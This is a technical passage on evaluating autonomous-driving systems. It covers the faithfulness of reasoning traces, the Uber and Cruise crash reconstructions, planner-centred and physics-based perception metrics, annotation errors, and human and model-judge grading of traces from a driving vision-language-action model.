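Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because a binary definition may set an unrealistic bar. For example, the chain of Foutter and colleagues, taken literally, lets the path depend only on the meta-action, but the word "stop" does not specify the distance to the crossing. If a car's decision to stop came from its trace and its stopping point came from its cameras, its explanation would fail the binary definition, although most people would accept it as honest. A graded measure could credit the trace with the decision but not with the stopping point.

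Parcalabescu and Frank make a more basic objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They argue that many tests of faithfulness measure only self-consistency, meaning that they compare a model's outputs with one another and not with its internal process. On this view, none of the five links measures faithfulness, because four test self-consistency and the link to the images tests grounding.

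Foutter and colleagues largely concede the point. They describe their links as a behavioural substitute for mechanistic faithfulness and defend them as a filter. They also cite a 2025 paper by Zaman and Srivastava as evidence that many existing measures of faithfulness have limited power to diagnose causes. Another possible reply is that interventions do better than comparisons, because editing a trace and watching the plan shows whether the words have any effect. But a change in the plan shows only that the words can influence it, not that they determined the original plan. The dispute matters less when the plan and its explanation share a mistake, because even a perfect test of faithfulness would pass a model that accurately reported its own mistaken picture of the scene.

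### Tempe, 2018

Two investigated crashes show how a car on a real road can act on a mistaken perception of its surroundings. Neither car produced explanations, so the crashes are evidence only about perception and action.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's developmental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the system's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table condenses the report's timeline.

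| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response | Did the response fit the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way | Continued at about 71 km/h | Yes |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, out of the way | Continued | Yes |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane | Continued | Yes |
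| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | Continued | Yes |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it | Yes |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Held back braking for one second | No |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | No |

The system detected the pedestrian but never classified her as one, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the car's behaviour was reasonable for the scene the system had constructed, so a check of the action against that scene would have passed.

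The car could have stopped in time if the system had perceived the scene correctly. It was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand, when the system predicted that a vehicle would travel along the next lane. Stopping from its speed at that moment takes roughly 42 metres within the system's own limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could increase.

In the last 1.2 seconds, the system did register an imminent collision, but Uber had designed it to hold back braking for a second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The delay was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The design also ruled out hard braking merely to soften a collision that the car could no longer avoid. The response followed the design but did not fit the danger that the system had detected. Comparing perception with action would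 have raised an alarm, though far too late.

The car had begun to slow slightly before it detected the emergency, because its route included a right turn ahead. Someone who looked only at the speed might have mistaken this for a response to the pedestrian.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

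### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then moved off again with her underneath. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, analysed the car's data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel appended the analysis to its report on the incident.

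The pedestrian had crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. According to Exponent, the Cruise system accurately tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan until they collided. At that moment, it was predicting that neither would enter its lane, and the car continued at about 28 km/h, consistent with that prediction. Tracking of the pedestrian then became intermittent. The system started to brake and steer only a quarter of a second before the car hit the pedestrian, when it detected an unidentified object in the space ahead.

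After the impact, the software used tracking data from just before contact to work out where on the car the collision had occurred. The laser scanners that supplied these data had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view at that point. The software placed her at the side of the car, although she was in front of it, and classed the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to respond to this kind of side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop.

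The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system did not accept the position as a place to stop. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, the car moved off and dragged the pedestrian about six metres. Pulling over was the prescribed action for a side impact in any other lane, but the collision was not a side impact and the car was in the outermost lane.

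Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the American vehicle-safety regulator, gives the same account of a collision wrongly characterised as lateral. The recall covered 950 units of the software, and Cruise stated that its update would have kept the car stationary. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The damaging error was about where the pedestrian was. Exponent concluded that the intermittent classification of her did not affect the decision to pull over, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

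Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent states in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted when the Nissan struck her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, cites a calculation in Exponent's own report that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. She was then about 6.6 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 30 km/h. Stopping in that distance takes a steady deceleration of about 0.5 g (half the acceleration due to gravity) if the brakes act at once, and over 0.8 g if they act after 0.3 seconds. Koopman's claim is therefore physically credible, but only if the car responds very quickly.

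Koopman also criticises what the Cruise car did earlier, as the pedestrian first crossed its lane. The car accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because the system predicted, correctly, that she would be clear before it arrived. Koopman points out that California's road rules require a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce speed. The car may therefore have broken the law even though its action fitted an accurate prediction, and comparing the system's own outputs with each other would not reveal this. When the regulator, NHTSA, investigated Cruise, it also identified two public reports of the company's cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

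The trapped pedestrian resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel's rotation stopped matching that of the others. The software registered the mismatch as a degraded state of the vehicle and finally stopped the car. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Her legs had been visible in the left-side camera throughout, but the system never classified or tracked them.

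## How is perception tested without letting the planner decide which errors count?

Engineers can test perception by comparing the system's list of objects with a list made without the planner, then ranking the mistakes by the harm they could cause on the road. Many researchers instead rank mistakes by how much they change what a planner does. This removes harmless mistakes from the score, but it also removes any dangerous mistake that the planner would not have reacted to.

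### Ordinary detection scores

A detector draws a box around each object it finds. A scoring program then matches these boxes to labelled objects, for instance when their centres lie within two metres of each other. An unmatched object counts as a miss, and an unmatched box as a phantom. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its boxes that match a labelled object. Accepting less confident detections usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under a graph of precision against recall, and developers usually average it over classes such as cars and pedestrians.

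These scores need no planner, but they don't account for where an object is. Missing a pedestrian on the crossing ahead lowers recall as much as missing one on the pavement behind.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, demonstrated the problem on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The dataset's official score, the nuScenes Detection Score, combines average precision with errors in properties such as position, size, heading and speed. When they removed five vehicles from each scene, the score was roughly the same regardless of how far away the missing vehicles were or how fast they were moving.

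### Running the planner twice

Their alternative is the planning KL-divergence (PKL). A planner receives the labelled objects and returns a probability for each place the car might be at each future moment. It then receives the detector's objects and does the same again. PKL adds up the differences between the two forecasts:

PKL = sum over future moments of D(P ‖ Q)

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over positions x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

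P is the forecast from the true objects and Q is the forecast from the detected ones. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the forecasts are identical. D is large when Q gives little probability to places where the car would probably be if its perception were correct.

The planner was a neural network that Philion and colleagues trained on about 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. It divides the road into squares 0.3 metres wide, but three positions are enough to show the calculation. The invented figures below are the chances that the car in the pedestrian example will be before, on or beyond the crossing in four seconds.

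| Mistake | Forecast from true objects | Forecast from detected objects | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the pedestrian on the crossing | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 1.78 |
| Misses a car parked in a side street | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.88, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Adds a phantom pedestrian to an empty crossing | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.90 |
| Misses the pedestrian, but the planner ignores pedestrians | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0 |

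For the missed pedestrian, the sum is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.70), or 1.78. For the parked car, it is close to zero, as it should be. But if the planner ignores pedestrians, a detector can miss them all and still get a perfect score, because the car would have driven into the crossing anyway.

People can also be irrelevant to a planner's decision for the moment. One leading detector got its best PKL in a stretch of driving where it reported several phantom pedestrians while the car waited at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that a robotaxi may need to detect people on the pavement accurately, and they do not recommend relying on PKL alone. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) reports that the same detector's average PKL was 0.77 over all samples and 0.13 when the car was stationary, although its mean average precision was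 slightly worse when stationary (0.49 against 0.53). The planner also received no route, so it might not be able to predict which way the car would turn at a junction.

PKL seems to match people's idea of danger better than the nuScenes score does. Philion and colleagues chose 75 scenes in which the two metrics gave opposite rankings of how dangerous two sets of detections were. Online workers agreed with PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses, though some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

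Evidence from simulated driving is less favourable to planner-centred scores. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors that used lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, one at a time into the same driving system. Each version drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in the CARLA simulator. For the planner-centred scores, they measured the distance between the path planned from true objects and the path planned from detected ones. They did not test PKL itself.

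| Score | Correlation with overall driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Distance between their end points | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The 16 detectors were eight designs at two stages of training, and all of them fed one planner, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap for collisions is larger. Average precision weighted towards nearby objects had the strongest correlation with collisions, at 0.955, and that calculation needs only the distance to each object.

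### Pricing errors with the planner's own costs

In the invented example, a phantom pedestrian gets a slightly larger penalty than a missed one (1.90 against 1.78), although the phantom causes a needless stop and the miss may kill someone. PKL measures how much the car's behaviour changes, and Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, argue that the size of this change correlates weakly, and sometimes negatively, with the consequences. In one of their illustrations, a car makes a long detour round a cone that isn't there, while in another it shifts only slightly and hits a cone.

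They propose using the planner's utility function, which gives each possible action a score. Their own planner's function rewards smooth motion, distance from obstacles, obedience to traffic rules and progress towards the destination. The planner chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Their measure, TIP (named after the paper's title), takes the best action given the true objects and calculates how far a perception error reduces its lead over an alternative:

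change in lead = [U(best) − U(alternative)] with detected objects − [U(best) − U(alternative)] with true objects

TIP is the most negative change over all the alternatives, and zero is a perfect score. Suppose hitting a pedestrian has a utility of −100, stopping −5, and continuing along an empty road 0. With the pedestrian in the object list, stopping scores 95 points higher than continuing. If the detector misses the pedestrian, stopping scores 5 points lower, so the difference changes by −100.

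TIP can detect mistakes that barely alter the path. In one of Li and Yang's recordings, a detector reported a phantom vehicle just in front of a slow car that was already braking. PKL changed little because the car was about to slow down anyway. But the planned jerk went from −0.72 to −76.4 metres per second cubed, a violent jolt, and TIP penalised the error heavily. When ten drivers judged pairs of scenarios on which the measures disagreed, they agreed with TIP over PKL 61% of the time.

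However, TIP does not quite measure consequences either. Using the same utilities, suppose the crossing is empty and the detector adds a phantom pedestrian. Driving on should score 5 points more than stopping, but it now scores 95 points less. The change is −100, the same as for the miss. The tester could instead take the action the car would choose after each mistake and score it in the true scene. That action would score 95 points below the best one after the miss, and 5 points below after the phantom.

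The utilities also come from the planner. Suppose its designers had set the utility of hitting a pedestrian at −3, which is better than the −5 for stopping. The car would then drive on even with perfect perception. Failing to detect the pedestrian would only increase the advantage of driving on, so TIP would be zero, just as PKL is zero for the planner that ignores pedestrians. The fault is now in the cost function, and if that function is written down, an engineer can read it and find the wrong number. A planner trained by imitation may not have a written cost function. When Li and Yang applied TIP to Philion and colleagues' planner, they had to use its path probabilities as utilities.

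Driving style also affects the score. Li and Yang removed a stationary obstacle from the object list of a car travelling at 14 metres per second. One version of the car limited its braking to 4 metres per second squared for comfort and needed about 30 metres to stop. Another could brake at 6 metres per second squared and needed about 20. For the gentler car, a miss at 30 metres scored worse under TIP than one at 20 or 25, because the car would have hit the nearer obstacles even after detecting them. This is useful for tuning that particular car, but it also means that a detector is penalised less for missing an obstacle at 25 metres because the planner brakes gently, even though the other car could have stopped in time.

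Li and Yang accept that their scores depend on the planner. They advise validating the planner first, then comparing only scores that come from that same planner. Their own planner drove about 111 miles between human interventions in weekly urban road tests.

### Searching for errors that cause a crash

A planner can be part of a perception test without setting the standard if the tester counts collisions with real objects. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, did this with a neural network that imitates a detector's mistakes. The method has four steps:

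1. They ran a real detector on recorded scenes and stored its boxes alongside the labels.
2. They trained the network to turn labelled objects and a map into boxes with similar mistakes, including misses, phantoms, duplicates and wrong positions. A set of adjustable variables for each object controls the mistakes, so the network can produce many versions of the same scene.
3. Starting from a typical version, a search program adjusted those variables to bring the planned path closer to a real object. It limited how far each variable could move, measured in standard deviations, to keep the mistakes plausible.
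4. It recorded a collision if the planned path overlapped a labelled object within three seconds.

The researchers imitated three camera-based detectors and tested a separate version of a simple planner, trained on expert paths, with each one. The table gives the share of nuScenes validation scenes in which the plan led to a collision.

| Detector | Real detections | Imitated detections, no search | Search within 1 standard deviation | Search within 3 standard deviations |
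|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

BEVFormer had the largest rise, at 85% in relative terms, or just under three percentage points. The search often worked by making the planner accelerate or brake suddenly in stationary traffic. The errors that led to collisions were typically no larger than those DETR3D actually made on the same recordings, so the size of an error is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

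Because the search targets bad cases, these rates do not estimate how often a detector would cause a crash. The test is also open-loop, so other road users could not brake or swerve. The planner still influences the result. A planner that ignored pedestrians would hit them whether or not the detector found them, so its collision rate would be high but would not rise when the detector missed one. A tester who looked only at the change in collision rate would conclude that missing pedestrians does no harm.

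EMPERROR, PKL and TIP all change the list of objects that a planner receives, so a tester cannot apply them directly to Alpamayo 1.5. Hanselmann and colleagues leave extending their method to a network's internal features for future work. A tester can question such a model about the scene, and can also train a probe to find out whether the model's internal state encodes an obstacle.

### Measures from 2025 and 2026

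Some newer measures still select objects by their relevance to planning. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes an average precision score that counts only objects in view that significantly affect motion planning. *EPSM* (2025) combines the risk from object errors with the risk from lane errors, because one can affect the other. On the DeepAccident dataset, it identified dangerous errors that conventional scores missed.

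*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using the planner to choose which parts of an image to examine in detail. A detector first examines a low-resolution image, and a planner chooses an action such as keeping speed or braking hard. The program then inserts hypothetical objects at different places in the scene. A detector examines at higher resolution the places where such an object would change the action, along with any detected objects on which the current action depends. On three datasets, this method produced the same action as high-resolution detection over the whole image in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using 22% to 27% of the pixels.

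That is a large saving, but an action counts as correct whenever it matches the one the high-resolution detector would have led to. If that detector also misses the pedestrian, driving on counts as correct. If the planner ignores pedestrians, inserting a hypothetical one would never change the action, so it would not prompt the program to check the crossing for them.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, remove the planner altogether. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If the object is not moving along the road, the formula is

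braking needed = v² / (2 × (distance − v × reaction time))

where v is the car's speed. Kaul and colleagues applied their measures to cars and trucks, but the same physics works for the pedestrian 22 metres ahead. With the car travelling at 8 metres per second and their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the result depends on how long the detector goes on missing the pedestrian.

| Time since the pedestrian stepped out | Distance left | Braking needed |
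|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 22 m | 1.6 m/s² |
| 1 s | 14 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 2 s | 6 m | 8.9 m/s² |

The score for a miss is the highest value it reaches. Kaul and colleagues treat 4 metres per second squared as critical, so a two-second miss is well over the limit whether or not any planner would have braked. Phantoms have a separate score, which is the speed the car would lose by braking for them. One phantom that lasted 12 seconds and required average braking of 1.46 metres per second squared scored 17.5 metres per second. Separate scores avoid treating a needless stop as equivalent to hitting someone. A third measure is how hard the car would have to steer to avoid the object.

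Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds when three detection systems were tested on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. It is less convincing that the errors above the thresholds were critical, since about 90% of the missed cars classed as critical in nuScenes were outside the path of the car carrying the sensors, typically more than 20 metres to one side.

These cars counted because the program first checks only whether two vehicles could physically meet within five seconds, and it has no information about lanes. A stricter check, which assumes that each vehicle continues its current motion, reduced the number of critical misses in nuScenes from 2,946 to 47, but it may overlook a vehicle that is about to turn across the car's path. Someone still has to judge which objects could matter, but a tester can now change that judgement and recalculate the scores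 without changing the car. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their measures to find cases worth investigating and warn against using them to certify safety.

### Errors in the labels

All these scores depend on labels, which for road recordings usually come from people or programs fitting boxes to lidar points. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, but the dataset gives every box from one scan the same timestamp. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres during the scan. If the lidar recorded the car's points 30 milliseconds after the timestamp, a box fitted to those points is 0.9 metres ahead of where the car was at the timestamp.

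Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found mistakes of this kind in Argoverse 2, a public truck dataset and one of their own. They estimated each vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of turn, shifted the lidar points to where they would have been at the labelled time, and moved the boxes to fit. Some original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, and fast-moving objects were the worst affected. The errors changed detector scores by more than the typical improvement from one state-of-the-art method to the next. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves only 15 centimetres during a scan, so this source of error matters much more for vehicles.

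Kaul and colleagues match a detection to a label only if their centres are within two metres of each other. If a label is 2.5 metres from the real car and the detector places the car perfectly, the program counts two errors, a miss at the label's position and a false detection at the car's. A detector trained on such labels may learn to reproduce the displacement and score better as a result.

Labels can also omit the same objects that the detector misses. In Li and Yang's experiments, professional annotators labelled objects using data from the same onboard lidar as the detector under test. If an object reflected too few laser points for either the annotators or the detector to notice it, no score would count it as a miss.

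### Checking one sensor against another

A second type of sensor can reveal some of these omissions. If a camera detects a pedestrian where the lidar detects nothing, at least one of them is wrong. This comparison needs no labels, so a car can make it while driving. Agreement between the two sensors is stronger evidence than agreement between a reasoning trace and a plan, because a camera and a lidar often fail for different reasons.

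A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. A majority vote with a third sensor, such as radar, can identify the faulty one, as long as no more than one is wrong. But in dense fog, the camera and lidar can both miss a pedestrian that the radar, which fog affects less, still detects. The vote would then reject the radar's reading, the only correct one.

The comparison also depends on software recognising what each sensor records. In the San Francisco crash, the Cruise system never classified the trapped pedestrian's legs, so a program comparing lists of detected objects would have had no entry for them from the side camera.

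Many systems combine the sensor data before detection, which can improve detection but leaves no separate lists to compare. One of the three systems that Kaul and colleagues tested combined lidar and camera data. On nuScenes it reported 3,440 phantom cars, counting each continuous track once, against 36,239 and 40,172 for the two systems that used lidar alone. But it missed more real cars, 3,865 against 3,252 and 3,554. All three systems used the same confidence threshold, which may have been a stricter cutoff for the combined system and so reduced its reports of both phantom and real cars.

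Two detectors can also make the same error because they were trained on the same faulty labels. If an engineer trains a camera detector and a lidar detector on mistimed labels, both may place a fast car two metres from its true position. Comparing their outputs with each other or with the labels would not reveal the error. The engineer would need an independent measurement of the car's position, such as one from a satellite receiver in that car.

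## How is the stated reasoning tested against the scene?

A program can match a detector's boxes directly to labelled objects, but a reasoning trace is written in words, so its claims have to be identified before they can be compared with the scene. Researchers have either had people or language models read the trace alongside the camera images, or used a program to search the trace for keywords and look for matching objects in the labels. The two methods differ most in how they treat omissions from the trace.

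### A three-part test

Yu and colleagues had people read 150 traces from Alpamayo 1.5. Their test of a trace c, written from observations o, is

reliable(c, o) = G(c, o) and S(m(c), o) and L(c, o)

where m(c) stands for the manoeuvres that the trace proposes. A reliable trace passes all three parts:

- Grounding (G): every claim that the trace uses to justify the manoeuvre is accurate, and the camera images support it. "Stop because the light is red" passes only if the relevant light is visibly red.
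- Safety (S): the manoeuvre is safe in the real scene. It must not make a collision unavoidable, put others at significant risk, take the car off the road or break a safety-related traffic law.
- Coherence (L): the claims plausibly justify the manoeuvre. A trace fails if it proposes yielding to a merging vehicle by moving into that vehicle's lane.

To pass the grounding part, a claim must be supported by the images. If a trace mentions a slower vehicle ahead and the images don't make the relative speed clear, the annotators reject it, even if the vehicle really is slower. A grounding failure can therefore mean that a claim was false or only that it lacked support.

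Here are four possible traces for the pedestrian example, assuming a dry road with no traffic light and no vehicle ahead.

| Trace | Grounded | Safe | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop for the pedestrian on the crossing" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Stop for the red light" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Keep speed, since there is no vehicle ahead" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Stop, since the road is dry" | Yes | Yes | No |

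The third trace contains no false statement, but it leaves out the pedestrian. The grounding part cannot detect this omission because it checks only the claims a trace makes. The safety part detects the problem because keeping speed would take the car into the crossing. Under this test, an omission counts against a trace only if the proposed manoeuvre is unsafe as a result.

### Why the annotators did not use the plan

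Yu and colleagues kept the planned trajectory out of these judgements. Seeing it could have changed how annotators judged a vague trace such as "Slow down for the hazard ahead". If the trajectory stopped before the crossing, they might have assumed that the hazard was the pedestrian and approved the trace. If it continued without stopping, they might have rejected the same words.

That would also have distorted a later step, in which Yu and colleagues measured how often the plans matched the reliable traces. If annotators had approved traces partly because the plans fit them, the reliable group would have contained too many matching pairs.

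Showing a model the path a car took can considerably distort its explanation of the driving. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, had models write driving rationales with and without the path that the recorded car went on to take. Human raters found severe hallucinations in 50.0% of the rationales written with the path and 29.0% of those written without it. In direct comparisons, the rationales written without the path won 60.5% of the time, and those written with it won 24.0%. One rationale written with the path cited a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist.

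That experiment tested models that write explanations rather than people who judge them, and the path came from a human driver. It shows that the risk is real, but not how much it would have affected Yu and colleagues' annotators. Even when the plan is hidden, the trace itself still influences annotators. An annotator will look for a pedestrian after reading "Stop for the pedestrian", but may not after reading "Keep lane".

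### What the 150 traces showed

Of the 150 traces, 100 passed all three parts. Of the 50 that failed, 43 had a grounding failure, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were incoherent. These counts add up to more than 50 because 6 traces failed two parts. In one grounding failure, the stated reason for keeping a distance was a lead vehicle "directly ahead in our lane", but that vehicle was in the next lane. One unsafe trace proposed nudging left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposite lane.

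Reliability varied widely with the manoeuvre.

| Manoeuvre in the trace | Reliable traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 61 of 75 | 81% |
| Holding a set speed | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Following a lead vehicle | 40 of 52 | 77% |
| Adjusting speed to find a gap | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| Changing lane | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Accelerating to overtake | 3 of 10 | 30% |

A trace can appear in two rows, because it may propose one manoeuvre for speed and another for direction.

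A trace usually needs one fact to justify following a vehicle, that there is a vehicle ahead in the same lane. A lane change may depend on which lane the car is in, whether there is a gap in the next one and where the route goes. Traces were reliable in 11 of the 25 cases where they cited the route as a reason, and in 44 of the 82 where they cited lanes or lane markings. Yu and colleagues conclude that the traces are more reliable about what the cameras show directly than about what the model has to infer.

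The yielding figure is much weaker evidence than the one for lane changes. Even if the eight traces were a random sample, 3 of 8 would be compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%. The row also includes only traces in which Alpamayo proposed yielding, because Yu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sort them by the text of each trace. If Alpamayo overlooked a pedestrian and wrote "Keep lane", the trace would count under lane keeping, so the yielding figure does not measure how often the model detects a need to yield.

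The 67% figure is also not an estimate of reliability in ordinary driving. Yu and colleagues ran the model in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open simulator, on scenes reconstructed from real drives. They first chose scenes to cover 40 categories, then favoured runs that added decisions or causes not yet in the sample, and sampled at random only once new kinds had stopped appearing. This selection brings in rare manoeuvres, which also have the least reliable traces. At the reliability rates in the table, about 79% of traces would be reliable if 95% proposed keeping lane and 5% proposed changing lane.

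The labels are uncertain because one annotator judged most of the traces alone. The second annotator judged 10 traces and agreed on 9, which is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 56%.

Annotators agreed less often on a harder set. Yu and colleagues ran the model in 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and picked out 19 cases in which they judged the trace reliable and the plan unsafe. A second annotator judged the trace reliable in 13 of the 19. If the same thing happened in the main set, a second annotator would reject some of the 100 traces judged reliable there, though those traces were probably easier to judge.

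### Matching words to labelled objects

A program can avoid differences between annotators by applying one fixed rule. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, collected 300 outputs from Alpamayo-R1, three for each of 100 recorded clips. Their program searched each trace for keywords in ten categories of object, such as "lead vehicle" and "pedestrian". It then compared these with automatically generated labels from within half a second of the prediction:

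entity score = |N ∩ P| / |N ∪ R|

N is the set of objects named in the trace, P is the set present in the scene, and R is the set of objects in P close enough to count as relevant. The numerator counts the named objects that are present. The denominator counts all objects that are named or relevant, so the score falls when a trace includes an object that isn't there or omits a relevant one. Mayumu and colleagues wanted to penalise both errors because an invented obstacle can cause a needless stop and a missed one can cause a collision.

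The 282 outputs with obstacle data scored 35.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 31.0 points. Mayumu and colleagues also counted one missed pedestrian in each of 94 outputs, a third of the total, and call this a critical safety blind spot.

This measure is flawed because it treats anything the stated reasoning leaves out as something the model failed to see. Suppose the street in the pedestrian example also has a lead vehicle beyond the crossing, a car in the next lane and cross traffic at a junction, all close enough to be relevant. If the reasoning mentions only the pedestrian, the measure counts the other vehicles as missed, even if the model detected them.

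| Trace | Named and present | Named or relevant | Entity score | Judged by the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop for the pedestrian on the crossing" | 1 | 4 | 25% | Right |
| "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" | 1 | 4 | 25% | Leaves out the reason to stop |
| "Keep speed, since the pedestrian, lead vehicle, adjacent car and cross traffic are all out of the way" | 4 | 4 | 100% | False and dangerous |
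| "Stop for the tram" (there is no tram) | 0 | 5 | 0% | Invented reason |

The first trace loses three-quarters of the marks for being brief, which is how NVIDIA trained the model to write. NVIDIA's labelling procedure keeps only the causes that directly influenced the decision, so a model trained on those labels will often name just one cause.

Most of the shortfall in the real scores must come from relevant objects that the traces left out. Mayumu and colleagues found 25 invented objects. Even if each one had cut a different output's score from 100% to zero, the average would have fallen by only 25/282, or 8.9 points. The average was 64.7 points below perfect, so omissions account for at least 55.8 of those points, provided the 25 include every object that was named but absent.

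The 94 missed pedestrians may include some the model overlooked, but they probably also include people who had no bearing on the decision. A pedestrian counts as relevant anywhere within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, which includes someone on the pavement behind it. There were also fewer than 94 people if the same person went unmentioned in several outputs for one clip. With three outputs per clip, all 94 omissions could come from as few as 32 clips.

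The rules can also be too lenient. Mayumu and colleagues' program confirmed 98.1% of mentions of a lead vehicle, but it accepted any vehicle ahead that was less than 4 metres to either side. Lanes are often about 3.5 metres wide, so a car in the next lane can count as a lead vehicle. The program might therefore have accepted the trace that Yu and colleagues rejected for saying that a car in the next lane was directly ahead. The obstacle labels cover only cars, people, trailers and trams, so the program cannot use them to confirm that a light is red.

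Mayumu and colleagues also report that outputs with an overall fidelity of at least 0.5 had a lower average displacement error than the rest, 1.69 metres against 2.28. But the published averages imply that overall fidelity is the mean of the entity score and a score of 0 or 1 for whether the plan carries out the stated action. Any output that scores 1 for the action therefore reaches 0.5, whatever objects it names. Since the comparison mostly separates traces that match their plans from those that don't, it is little evidence that the entity score predicts good driving.

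Yu and colleagues' grounding test has the opposite bias, because each extra claim gives a trace another chance to fail. If each claim is true 90% of the time, independently of the others, a trace with one claim passes 90% of the time and a trace with six passes 53% of the time. A model could score well on grounding by making very few claims, so the test also needs its safety part.

Huang and colleagues' method gives more weight to the evidence that matters most. A vision-language model examines the scene without the recorded path and lists what a good explanation should cover, giving each item a weight. The same model later checks the trace against the list:

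score = total weight of the items covered / total weight of all items

Suppose the list gives the pedestrian a weight of 3, the duty to give way 2 and the car in the next lane 1. "Give way to the pedestrian on the crossing" covers the first two items and scores 5/6, or 83%, although it omits the car. The weakness is that the model checks the trace without the images and can only award marks, not deduct them, so adding an imaginary red light to the trace would probably not lower the score. If the model missed the pedestrian when it wrote the list, the list will not include them.

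### Model judges

Human annotation is too slow for some uses. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes training a program to predict whether an unfinished trace would turn out to be correct, which required verdicts on 49,303 driving traces. The judge was a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It receives one image from each of four cameras and up to six traces that Alpamayo 1.5 wrote for the same scene, and marks each trace "Yes", "No" or "unclear". A "Yes" requires both supported claims and appropriate behaviour.

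The judge approved 75.9% of the 730 traces kept out of training. This figure is not comparable with the 66.7% that Yu and colleagues found, because the two studies selected and counted traces differently. Karnik and colleagues kept only scenes in which the model's traces contradicted one another, and they discarded traces marked "unclear". Yu and colleagues counted unsupported claims as failures. If 60 traces out of 100 are right, 20 are wrong and 20 are unclear, discarding the unclear traces gives 75% and counting them as failures gives 60%.

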